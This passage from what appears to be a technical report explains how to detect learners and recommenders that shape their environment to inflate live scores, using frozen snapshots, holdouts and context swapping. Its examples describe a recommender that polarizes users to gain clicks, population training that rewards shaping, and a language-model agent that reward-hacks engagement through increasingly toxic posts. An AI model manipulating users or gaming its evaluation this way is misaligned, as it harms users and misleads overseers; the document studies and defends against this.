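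Chislett and colleagues consider holdouts much easier to justify when predictions do not affect people's well-being, as when a social network predicts clicks on advertisements. If the candidate may be manipulating its users, the site could instead have to justify exposing everyone outside the holdout, since the holdout protects the users in it.

### Scoring two groups under the same policy

A holdout compares people who have different histories and also see different policies. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) gave both groups the same policy again after the test to isolate the effect of history. They wanted to know whether people learn to ignore Google's search advertisements after seeing many poor ones, or pay more attention after seeing good ones. They describe the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, which summarises their conference paper of the same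 year, *Focusing on the Long-term*.

Their experiment has three periods. In the first, both groups get the existing system, A, to confirm that the groups behave alike. Then one group gets the changed system, B, while the other stays on A, usually for about three months. Finally, both groups get A again. Since everyone now sees the same system, any difference in how often the two groups click comes from what they saw before.

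Running the A/B test for longer did not work because the immediate effect of B varied with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Even small variations could hide the slow change in users, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for them with a statistical model. The final period avoids this problem because it has no immediate effect to correct for.

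This method gives results only after months of treatment. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second experiment that serves B to a new random selection of users every day. It is called the "cookie-day" experiment because Google identifies users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. The newly selected users almost always see A on other days, so they have the same habits as the control group. Comparing them each day with users who have seen B since the start shows the change in users as it happens.

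On the video site, suppose again that the candidate works through viewers' habits. The two experiments then supply all four cells of the earlier four-way comparison:

| Who is watching | Scored under the baseline | Scored under the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers used to the baseline | 10.0 (control group) | 10.2 (daily random selection) |
| Viewers used to the candidate | 11.5 (final period) | 12.0 (long-term group) |

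The daily comparison gives the gap of 1.8 minutes without a log or simulator. The daily selection provides a frozen score from real people whom the candidate has barely had time to change, so the comparison avoids the weak overlap and impossible collisions that occur in replays.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. If the cliffhanger habit followed such a curve and half of it formed in 30 days, a two-week test would show about 0.5 of the 1.8 minutes, and a 90-day test would show about 1.6.

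Google also changed its decisions because of these measurements. In 2011, it revised the formula that ranks advertisements to put more weight on people's satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report a positive effect on both users and the business, although short-term tests might have suggested that more advertisements bring more money.

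Users readjust to the baseline during the final period, so the operator has to measure them before the habit fades. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that random selection by cookie cannot capture how advertisers or publishers respond. On the video site, a changed catalogue would reach every group, so its effect would not show up in these comparisons or in an ordinary A/B test.

Over the three months, a personalised recommender also learns about its viewers while they learn about it. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that the daily comparison is then a biased measure of what users have learned. Part of the 1.8 minutes might come from the recommender having better viewing records. To separate this from user learning, an operator has to vary the recommender's stored information separately from the users, for example by context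 swapping.

The daily selections also need a large pool of users and changes to the testing software. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for Microsoft that needs only an ordinary A/B test and checks whether the difference between the two groups grows or shrinks over time. This method can detect small changes more easily, but it is more vulnerable to seasonal effects that differ between the groups.

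One of their examples shows why it matters how the live score changes over time. On the msn.com homepage, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the extra clicks on the button fell quickly each day, apparently because people had expected the old website and kept clicking until they understood the change. Microsoft stopped the test early. A search that used the live score from the first days would have promoted a button that confused people.

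### When a later candidate collects the benefit

All these designs measure a candidate's effect on its own score. But when a search tests candidates one after another on the same users, one candidate can change the environment in a way that raises a later candidate's score.

Suppose the video site tests the cliffhanger recommender for a month, rejects it, and then tests a harmless candidate that is no better than the baseline. The viewers still have their new habit, so the harmless candidate scores 11.5 minutes and appears to beat the baseline's old score of 10.0 by 1.5 minutes. A fresh snapshot would also include the habit, so the candidate's frozen and live scores would match and it would pass the test. That result is correct, because the candidate did not change the viewers. But the search may now promote the candidate and its descendants for a benefit they did not create.

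The responsive coin from the earlier example shows that such a sequence can even beat the best single candidate. Suppose the coin adapts slowly to whoever is forecasting. The best single forecaster says 80% and has a live loss of 0.205. A forecaster who says 100% pushes the true chance of heads up to 77.5% and has a loss of 0.225, so a search would reject it. If the next forecaster says 77.5%, it matches the true chance at first and its loss is 0.174. If it kept forecasting for long enough, the coin would drift back and the forecaster's loss would rise to 0.205, no better than that of the 80% forecaster.

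The successor's score is S(θ₂, D(θ₁)), where θ₁ shapes the environment and θ₂ is scored in it. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same expression for a different purpose. In one of its examples, a bank shows the public a simple credit model, so that people adapt their finances to it, while a secret model decides who gets a loan. In another, an airline advertises one price on comparison sites and charges a different one when people book.

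The paper proves that the best pair of models always does at least as well for the institution as the best single model. Under certain mathematical conditions, the pair does strictly better whenever the best single model is not also the best response to the data it produces. The 80% forecaster is an example, because a forecast of 72.5% would do better on the coin that the forecaster creates. The theorem explains why splitting the work between two candidates can help. But the paper's institution chooses both models together and deceives people deliberately, whereas a search can exploit carry-over without planning to, as long as its record credits the successor with the benefit. The paper's framework does not describe a search that tests candidates in sequence, how long the first candidate's influence lasts, or how selection passes the benefit on.

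The operator can remove the false credit by comparing each candidate with a baseline group that has the same history and runs at the same time. In the month after the cliffhanger test, that group would also score 11.5, so the harmless candidate's lead would be zero. This comparison does not show which recommender caused the habit. To find out, the operator can give the successor to two groups, one that previously had the cliffhanger recommender and one that previously had the baseline. The difference in the successor's score between the two groups is the benefit it inherited, which the operator can attribute to the predecessor.

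Testing every ordered pair of candidates soon becomes impractical, since 20 candidates make 380 pairs. Giving the candidates to different groups of users in different random orders takes fewer tests and shows which candidates, on average, raise the scores of those that follow. This works if a candidate's influence on users fades after one or two turns. If it lasts longer, each score reflects a whole series of earlier candidates, and only a group that has used none of them shows what users were like before the search began.

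## Telling shaping from other causes of a gap

In the invented video site example, we know that the cliffhanger recommender gave viewers a new habit. Someone running a real search would see only that one of many candidates scored 12.0 minutes live and 10.2 frozen. Luck, a popular new series or a flaw in the replay could also explain the gap.

### Six other explanations

| Cause | Sign of the gap | Signature | Check |
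|---|---|---|---|
| Environment shaping | Positive | The environment has changed, and the candidate needs the change to keep its advantage | Undo the change while the candidate keeps running |
| Selection on noise | Positive after selection on live scores, negative after selection on frozen scores | The gap shrinks on rescoring | Score the winner afresh in both environments |
| Drift over time | Either | The baseline's live score moves too | Run the baseline at the same time and subtract its gap |
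| Poor overlap with the log | Either | The gap grows as the candidate departs further from the logged choices | Score milder variants that stay close to the log |
| Simulator error | Either | The gap depends on the simulator | Repeat the test in other simulators and compare their reactions with real ones |
| Overfitting to the snapshot | Negative | The frozen score falls on a new snapshot | Take a second snapshot under the same baseline |
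| Novelty | Usually positive at first | The gap fades as people get used to the candidate | Follow the same people over time |

Causes of negative gaps matter too, because they can cancel a positive gap from shaping. If a search has tuned its candidates to one snapshot for many rounds, their frozen scores may be too high by as much as shaping raises their live scores.

Poor overlap can distort a frozen score badly. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that decides how large a bonus to offer people for watching an advertisement. The offline scorer uses real logged requests to predict what would have happened if a candidate had set the bonus. The log included bonuses up to 50% above or below the usual amount. A scorer trained only on bonuses within 20% of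 the usual amount had a revenue prediction error of 30% inside that range and 99% outside it.

Novelty is harder to separate from shaping, because people really are reacting to the candidate. Sadeghi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a bug showed users a blank page, and views of the page soared because people kept refreshing it. But a novelty effect fades, while a habit usually takes time to form and then lasts. Plotting the effect against the number of days each person has seen the change is misleading, because the people with the most days are probably the most loyal users. A change that suits loyal users would then seem to grow stronger with exposure.

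The table assumes that both scores use the same metric. Some comparisons of coding agents are inconclusive because they do not.

### The winner's luck

Suppose a search scores 100 equally good candidates and picks the one with the highest live score. If the noise in each live score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner's live score will be about 1.25 points too high on average, because the highest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A frozen score from separate data doesn't have this bias, so the winner's live score will exceed its frozen score by about 1.25 points on average, even though no candidate changed its environment.

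This causes many false alarms. If frozen scores are as noisy as live scores, the gap of a randomly chosen candidate has a standard deviation of 0.71 points and exceeds 1.39 points only 2.5% of the time. The winner's gap exceeds that threshold about 40% of the time.

Selecting on frozen scores causes the opposite error. The winner's frozen score is then 1.25 points too high, so a winner that gains 1.25 points from shaping has no gap on average. Many searches use frozen scores to make a shortlist and live scores to choose from it, which inflates both scores by amounts that are hard to calculate.

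The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, to about 1.6 points for 1,000 candidates and 1.9 for 10,000. It is smaller when the candidates' true scores differ. If those scores also had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 100 would lead the average by about 1.8 points, half of it due to luck.

The remedy is to discard the scores that selected the winner and score it again in both environments. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways to correct the bias without a new experiment. It distinguishes two errors, both called the "winner's curse". The global error is the winner's measured score minus the true score of the best candidate. The selective error, the one that distorts the gap, is the winner's measured score minus its own true score.

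In their simulations, cross-fitting, which selects the winner on one part of the data and estimates its score on another, worked best when the candidates were similar, while the uncorrected score worked best when they differed greatly. Candidates in a program search are often small rewrites of the same parent, so cross-fitting is usually the better choice there. But if all the data come from one week, the same holidays and news affect every part of it, so a new run is safer.

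Berman and colleagues also warn that a correction can add so much variance that the operator can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing system. A fresh test avoids this only if it is large enough.

### Comparing one gap with another

Fresh scores can still differ because the world has changed since the snapshot. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe an environment that changes both by itself and in response to a model:

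D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here D(θ) is the part that responds to the model θ, P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is the weight of the outside part at time t. Suppose α is constant, the snapshot dates from time 0 under the baseline φ, and the score is an average over people. The candidate's gap at time t is then

(1 − α)[S(θ, D(θ)) − S(θ, D(φ))] + α[S(θ, P_t) − S(θ, P_0)].

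The first term is shaping and the second is drift. If the baseline keeps running in its own environment, its gap is only drift, α[S(φ, P_t) − S(φ, P_0)]. Subtracting the baseline's gap from the candidate's removes any drift that affects both equally. If a holiday adds 0.6 minutes to every visit on the video site, the candidate's gap is 2.4 minutes and the baseline's is 0.6, which leaves the correct 1.8 minutes for shaping.

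The subtraction also removes errors that affect both frozen scores equally, such as a replay that undercounts every click, which is a good reason to compare gaps between candidates instead of interpreting one gap alone. But if the baseline group shares the changed environment, as in a partial rollout, the subtraction also removes some of the shaping.

Drift that favours one candidate remains after the subtraction. If an exceptionally good serial came out during the test, a recommender that promotes serials would gain more from it than the baseline would. Comparing long-term viewers with a daily random selection, as Google did, avoids this problem, because both groups have the same new serial to watch.

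Comparing gaps involves four noisy scores instead of two, but scoring both candidates on the same logged visits reduces the noise. The variance of a difference between two scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to err in the same direction. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows how much this can matter by comparing two fairly similar algorithms 10,000 times. The worse algorithm came out ahead in 27.49% of the trials when the comparison used averages from a simulated A/B test, but in only 9.05% when it used inverse propensity estimates from one shared log. Each inverse propensity estimate was noisier than an A/B average, but the two estimates' errors largely cancelled because they used the same visits.

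Konishi and colleagues also propose an estimator that gets some of this benefit in a live test by pooling data from both groups. In their experiments on video recommendation logs, it matched the accuracy of existing methods with half as much data. However, it assumes that people in both groups respond to a given video the same way. Shaping breaks that assumption, so pooling is unsuitable for the live half of the comparison.

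### How many users a test needs

Suppose 10% of visitors click, and the operator wants to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two equal groups. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p = 0.10 is the click rate and d = 0.002 is the difference. This gives about 353,000 users per group.

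Comparing the candidate's gap with the baseline's requires four cells, because each policy needs a frozen and a live score. If all four cells are independent, the difference between the gaps has twice the variance of a single gap, and each cell needs about 706,000 users, or 2.8 million in total. Using a shared snapshot for the two frozen scores can reduce this. If those scores have a correlation of 0.9 and are as precise as the live ones, about 390,000 users per cell are enough.

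*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) derives a similar formula for a test of whether predictions affect outcomes. The test gives people one of two predictions at random, regardless of their characteristics, and compares what happens to them. For the same click rates, the formula gives about 174,000 people per group. A test of that size would miss the difference about half the time, because the expected result only just reaches the significance threshold.

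They call settings where the available sample is too small to detect an effect "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, 10 people per group were enough when the two predictions led to very different outcomes, but even 10,000 were too few when the outcomes were nearly the same. By the formula above, a four-cell test with 10,000 independent users in each cell has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 1.7 points. An operator who reports no gap should therefore also report the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

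### What an ordinary gap looks like

No replay or simulator is perfect, so with enough users almost any gap becomes statistically significant. The operator also needs to know how large gaps usually are when nobody suspects shaping, and can use the gaps from past launches as a reference distribution.

Zhao and colleagues report four launches of their bonus system with both scores. Their offline scorer keeps the logged requests fixed, so it gives a frozen score. The figures are the change in net profit per user relative to the policy in use at the time:

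| Launch | Frozen lead | Live lead | Live minus frozen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9.0% | +7.7% | −1.3 |
| B | −2.4% | −0.9% | +1.5 |
| C | +8.2% | +8.0% | −0.2 |
| D | −8.6% | −6.6% | +2.0 |

The frozen and live leads had the same sign in all four launches, although the live result of launch B was indistinguishable from zero. The differences between the two leads average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If ordinary differences follow a normal distribution, these four launches give a 95% range of about −4.9 to +5.9 points for the next one. With 100 launches and the same average and spread, the range would be about −2.5 to +3.5, so a difference of 5 points would be suspicious, though it falls within the range that four launches give.

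The reference distribution applies only to the scorer that produced it. For launch C, a second offline method predicted a gain of only 3.6%, which would change the difference from −0.2 points to +4.4.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger record from Meta, comparing 489 offline predictions with the results of 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant. Each version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 test cases, and a classifier estimates how likely a user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then combines the classifier's score with other information to predict the live change in engagement.

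The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers fixed the formula. A prediction counts as a call if its uncertainty interval excludes zero, and a call is correct if the live result is significant in the same direction. F1 combines the share of calls that were correct with the share of significant live results that the calls identified.

| Offline score | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
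|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| Fitted formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |

The classifier made all 31 of its wrong-direction calls when comparing models in different capability tiers, where it made only one correct call. The formula fixed this mainly by taking the tier into account. For models in the same tier, the classifier alone reached an F1 of 63.0%, and the formula's 66.7% was not clearly better.

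An offline score can thus be wrong in the same direction for a whole class of candidates, even if none of them is shaping its users. The operator should therefore compare a suspicious gap with the gaps of similar candidates. For a search that makes small edits to one model, the same-tier results are more relevant than the overall 81.1%.

Fitting a formula to live results can also hide shaping. If earlier assistants raised engagement by making people dependent on them, the formula could learn to predict that gain and include it in the frozen score, which would shrink the gap. Li, Nath and colleagues acknowledge that a return within six hours does not show whether the assistant was useful. An operator who fits such a formula should leave out launches that may have involved shaping.

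The reference set should also include candidates that failed. *MUSE* (2025), a study of experiments with several treatments, cites earlier work showing that adding up only the significant results of A/B tests exaggerates their total effect. If the set contains only launched winners, luck has inflated many of their live scores, so ordinary gaps look larger than they are and real shaping is easier to miss.

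An operator with few past launches can create harmless ones for comparison. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a recommender that uses different settings for each of several random groups, then a regression to find which offline metrics predict the live results. The same method could produce 19 ordinary gaps in one test. If a new candidate's gap came from the same distribution, it would exceed all 19 only one time in 20. However, variants of one model probably have smaller gaps than a new design would.

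### Evidence that a gap comes from shaping

An unusually large gap is a reason to investigate, but it can have causes other than shaping. Before attributing the gap to shaping, the operator should measure a change in the environment, explain how the candidate caused that change and how the change raises the candidate's score, and show that the advantage disappears when the change is removed.

What to measure depends on the kind of change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where different cases arrive, from concept shift, where the relationship between a case and its outcome changes. A system that prioritises patients may change who comes to the hospital without changing how symptoms relate to illness. On the video site, the cliffhanger recommender might attract viewers who already like serials, or make existing viewers more likely to watch another episode.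 The operator can test the first possibility by comparing who visits, and the second by showing the same serials to similar viewers from both groups.

A measured change could still have an outside cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard to distinguish outside drift from change caused by predictions. It divides cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. After a set period, it swaps the groups' predictions. If predictions cause the change, the mix of incoming cases should shift in response to each swap, while outside drift would follow that schedule only by coincidence.

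In simulations, CheckerBoard detected stronger effects more often than weaker ones, and it usually still worked when there were sudden outside changes, unless these came more often than the swaps. One of two ordinary drift detectors never detected the influence of predictions, because the model's error rate did not rise. The other often detected it when run with a model that influenced the data, but such a detector cannot distinguish that influence from outside drift.

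The evidence for CheckerBoard is still limited. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although its significance threshold was 1%, and found nothing in a credit card dataset in which one class made up only 0.172% of the cases. These tests used only artificial feedback. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable in many hospitals or banks. The operator has to start early, because a model that has finished changing its environment causes no further drift to detect.

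A proposed mechanism should predict details that the other explanations do not. If cliffhangers created the habit, the extra minutes should follow the ends of episodes and be greatest among viewers who have seen many cliffhangers. An equal rise among people who never watched a serial would count against this explanation. A record showing that the candidate wrote to the file that counts minutes would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a change in the total. The operator should write down these predictions before looking at the data, because almost any explanation will fit some pattern in a large log.

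To test whether the advantage depends on the change, the operator has to restore the environment and keep the candidate running. Removing the candidate is not enough, because the benefit of a genuine improvement would disappear too. In ByteDance's launch C, Zhao and colleagues added a learned model of user responses to the training of the bonus policy, and profit rose by 7.96%. In launch D, they removed the model and profit fell by 6.56%. They had retrained the simpler policy on newer data, so newer data alone is unlikely to explain the earlier gain. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the added model caused it. But the frozen score had predicted almost the same gain, which suggests that the gain came from allocating bonuses better and did not depend on changing users.

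On the video site, the daily random selection provides viewers who have not acquired the habit. If the cliffhanger recommender scores 10.2 minutes with them, the habit accounts for the whole gap. If it scores 11.0, something else accounts for 0.8 minutes of the gap. If the operator suspects a change to a file, they can restore the clean copy and rerun the candidate.

The operator can't undo some changes, such as creators leaving the site. The operator can then look for a similar population that the candidate never reached, such as another country with its own catalogue. Comparing the two populations gives weaker evidence, because they may also differ for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

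## Learners and recommenders that change their users

We can check the comparison in settings where we already know how a learner can change its environment. Krueger and colleagues built two, which they call "unit tests" after the small checks programmers run on single parts of a program. In both, a learner's action affects the state it faces next, so the learner can give up some score now to get more later. Their paper reports how different training methods behave in these tests. The frozen scores and gaps below follow from the tests' rules but do not appear in the paper.

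### Playing against one's last move

In the reward test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | After a defection | After a cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by 1. The learner is supposed to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is shaping its environment by giving up present reward to improve the state in which it will be scored.

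A frozen run fixes the previous move whatever the candidate does. In a live run, a candidate that always makes the same move soon faces only that move:

| Candidate | Frozen after a defection | Frozen after a cooperation | Live | Gap, defection snapshot | Gap, cooperation snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Always cooperates | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
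| Cooperator's lead | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The cooperator loses by 1/2 on either snapshot and wins by 1/2 live. The gap between its live and frozen scores is 0 on the snapshot taken after a cooperation and 1 on the other, so an operator who used the first snapshot and looked only at the cooperator would find nothing wrong. The difference between the two candidates' gaps is 1 on both snapshots.

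The same holds for a candidate that cooperates at random in a share p of rounds. If cooperation precedes a share c of the moves in the snapshot, the candidate's gap is p − c, and subtracting the defector's gap of −c leaves p.

The reward is the sum of one term for the state and one for the action, so a better state adds the same amount to every candidate's frozen score. The difference between two candidates' frozen scores is therefore the same for every snapshot, and the choice of snapshot doesn't affect a comparison of their gaps between live and frozen scores. On the invented video site, that difference did change with the snapshot, so the comparison there would still depend partly on the snapshot.

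Krueger and colleagues also varied β, the immediate effect of cooperating on the reward, which is −1/2 in the main version. The cooperator leads by β on frozen scores and by 1 + β on live scores, so the difference between the two leads is always 1. If β is zero, the candidates' frozen scores are equal. If β is positive, the cooperator also wins on frozen scores, so a search that used only frozen scores would still select the candidate that shapes its environment.

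### Making a number easier to predict

In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with mean zero. The second always has variance 1. The first also has variance 1, unless the learner's last prediction of the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero. (The paper leaves this variance as a parameter; 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

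An honest candidate predicts zero for both numbers. A candidate that shapes its environment predicts zero for the first and slightly more than 0.5 for the second, which adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error. If the score is the sum of the two squared errors with its sign reversed, the results are:

| Candidate | Frozen, first number varies | Frozen, first number is zero | Live | Gap, first snapshot | Gap, second snapshot |
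|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −2.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0 | −1 |
| Shaping | −2.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The honest candidate leads by 0.25 on either snapshot but trails by 0.75 when scored live. The two gaps again differ by 1, which is the variance that the shaping candidate removes.

### Which training methods find the route

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and is revealed otherwise. The incentive to shape is present for every learner in both tests, and the experiments check which training methods reveal it.

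In the reward test, the basic learner has a single parameter, its probability of defecting. It adjusts this parameter using its present reward and treats its previous move as fixed, so in effect it follows the frozen lead and learns to defect. Population-based training can follow the live lead because its outer loop replaces the worst scorers with copies of the best after their earlier moves have taken effect.

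Both basic learners passed their tests, but many runs failed with the outer loop and a large population. In the reward test, the researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and varied the interval, the number of training steps between rounds of copying. Cooperation became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy a successful cooperator.

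The outer loop revealed the incentive even at an interval of one step, when its horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits a correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too and so has a better state. In their example, one of five cooperating learners switches to defection. It earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it. On the next step it earns −1/2, the lowest reward in the group, and the outer loop overwrites it. According to the reward table, its copy earns −1/2 one step later, less than the remaining cooperators.

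Two control experiments distinguished between these explanations. The researchers replaced the outer loop with one that maximizes total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if a longer horizon causes it.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with all weight on the immediate reward. The learner chose the action with the higher estimate, apart from occasional random moves. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time. Because it rarely switched, its defections mostly followed defections and its cooperation mostly followed cooperation, so its estimates leaned towards the live scores of −1/2 and 0. It settled on cooperation only when the researchers began each run with a cooperative state and a low estimate for defecting.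 Otherwise it always learned to defect.

The Q-learning result shows that an operator cannot get a frozen score just by using immediate rewards. If a candidate behaves the same way for a long time, even those rewards reflect the environment it has created.

An operator could also use the unit tests to check a search method before it reaches any users, by running the search on the reward test and counting how often its winners cooperate. A high count would show that the method can find a shaping route when one exists, but a low count would be weaker evidence that it can't, because a real site offers other routes and a longer search may find them.

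### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to another copy after each step. A learner that cooperates improves the state for the next learner in that copy, and it inherits a state that another learner left. If N is larger than the interval between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to a copy within that interval.

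Swapping reduced shaping to nearly the level of the basic learners in both unit tests, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because learners rotate in a fixed order, so each always follows the same neighbour. In a small population, the outer loop is more likely to replace that neighbour with a copy of the learner, which then benefits from its own behaviour.

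The same rotation could serve as a test. The operator scores each candidate once while it stays in its own copy and once while it rotates among copies that the baseline otherwise occupies. Staying gives the live score. Rotating approximates the frozen score, because the candidate keeps arriving in states that the baseline left. In the reward test, with a baseline that always defects, a constant cooperator would earn 0 by staying and −1 by rotating, while a constant defector would earn −1/2 either way. The cooperator's gap between live and frozen scores is therefore 1 larger than the defector's, the same difference as with a stored snapshot, but the operator doesn't need to restore a past state.

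This version of the test makes three demands:

- The copies must not influence each other, which rules out user groups that share a catalogue or have friends in common.
- The candidate must leave each copy before it benefits from its own changes and stay away until they fade. A habit that lasts months would require many copies or very long absences.
- The other occupants must not shape the environment in the same way. If the candidate rotated among its own siblings from the search, they could pass the same habit to each other's users, and its score would be high whether it stayed or moved.

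### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The recommender's choice can change both users' tastes and who visits. Users of the same type become more interested in articles like the top one, and they visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them.

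Twenty recommenders started with identical copies of the user population and learned to predict clicks. In half of the trials, an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. This copying made the recommenders' accuracy improve faster, but it also made their users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps.

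Users changed in every trial because the researchers built these reactions into the simulation. The evidence for a revealed incentive is the extra change in users when recommenders had the outer loop, compared with equally accurate recommenders without it. Recommenders with the outer loop changed their users more when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was below. The researchers infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the shift. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation, and the results held only when the initial mix of users was nearly even and the mix changed faster than users' tastes did.

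Users are easier to predict when only one type is left on the site, so it is hard to tell from live accuracy whether a recommender predicts well or has changed its users. A frozen score would help separate the two. The simulation started all twenty copies with the same users, so the researchers could have saved that population and tested every trained recommender on it. Two recommenders with equal live accuracy might then have had quite different frozen scores.

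On the simulated site, context swapping had no clear effect on the amount of change when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies drift apart, so the best recommendations in one may be poor in another. A rotation test would have the same problem. When a recommender moved, its score would fall partly because it had lost users it had changed and partly because it had never learned about the new ones. Resetting all the copies to the same state before each test would remove most of the second effect.

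### A recommender that learned to polarize

Krueger's simulated recommenders affected later users without planning to. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies a recommender that maximizes clicks over a series of recommendations, so it has a direct incentive to change its users now to get more clicks later.

They say that such a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. This also compares a frozen environment with a reactive one, but it uses two trained policies instead of two scores for one policy. In a simulator, a researcher can test for this by disabling the users' reactions and training again. The definition does not require the change in policy to raise the score,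 and two policies may differ for harmless reasons, so the scores are still worth comparing.

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Showing users items from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on items from their own side, up to 75%. This rule is based on studies of social media but greatly simplified. The recommender uses a basic form of Q-learning, chosen because it provably converges to the best policy.

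After training, the recommender treated left-wing users in three phases. In roughly the first quarter, it showed them centrist and left-wing items to infer what they liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing items, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing items, now that they were more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already preferred. The same phases appeared with types of user that were absent from training.

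A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows what a frozen score would add. Suppose the recommender splits the first quarter evenly between centrist and left-wing items. For a strong-left user whose tastes cannot change, the three phases would earn about 1.9, 0.8 and 6 clicks, for a total of 8.6 using unrounded figures. Showing her only left-wing items would earn 12. When her tastes can change, the three-phase plan earns more than 12 only if polarization raises her click rate in the second half above about 63%. At the 75% limit, it would earn 13.9 clicks, over 5 more than its frozen score, while the left-wing-only plan would score 12 both frozen and live.

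Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the series and then favours whichever source has done best so far. It earned similar rewards to the trained recommender, which they take as evidence that a safer policy would lose little reward. But the random third also shows people items from the opposing side, so some of the rule's clicks may come from polarization too, and equal live scores do not show that two policies changed their users equally.

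Everitt and colleagues would call this behaviour reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that the recommender changes how users move from one state to the next, but not the reward function, which is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers. A snapshot of the users' preferences would therefore expose the polarizing recommender, while a clean copy of the scoring code would not.

The paper also notes a drawback of freezing preferences. People develop new interests for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and a system that scores recommendations against an old model of their tastes would treat those interests as mistakes. The main difficulty in penalizing preference shifts is also telling natural changes from changes the recommender causes.

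The simulation shows that a learner can find this strategy when the opportunity exists, but not how often real recommenders do, since real users have more varied interests and the researchers built the polarization rule into the simulation. They called for tests with more realistic users and with the deep-learning version of Q-learning that industry uses.

Language models can produce a similar effect without further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes Twitter posts to gain engagement. It sees its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. Evaluation on a static dataset misses this behaviour because it scores answers to fixed prompts and never returns their consequences to the model.

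### Searches on live traffic

By 2026, companies were letting language-model agents run searches whose results reached real users. Four papers describe such systems. Wang and colleagues cover the search at YouTube, with its offline and online agents. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports a search at Meta over models that suggest queries when someone taps a search bar. Two papers come from the video app Kuaishou. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning shopping recommendations, and *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes improving a model that ranks advertisements.

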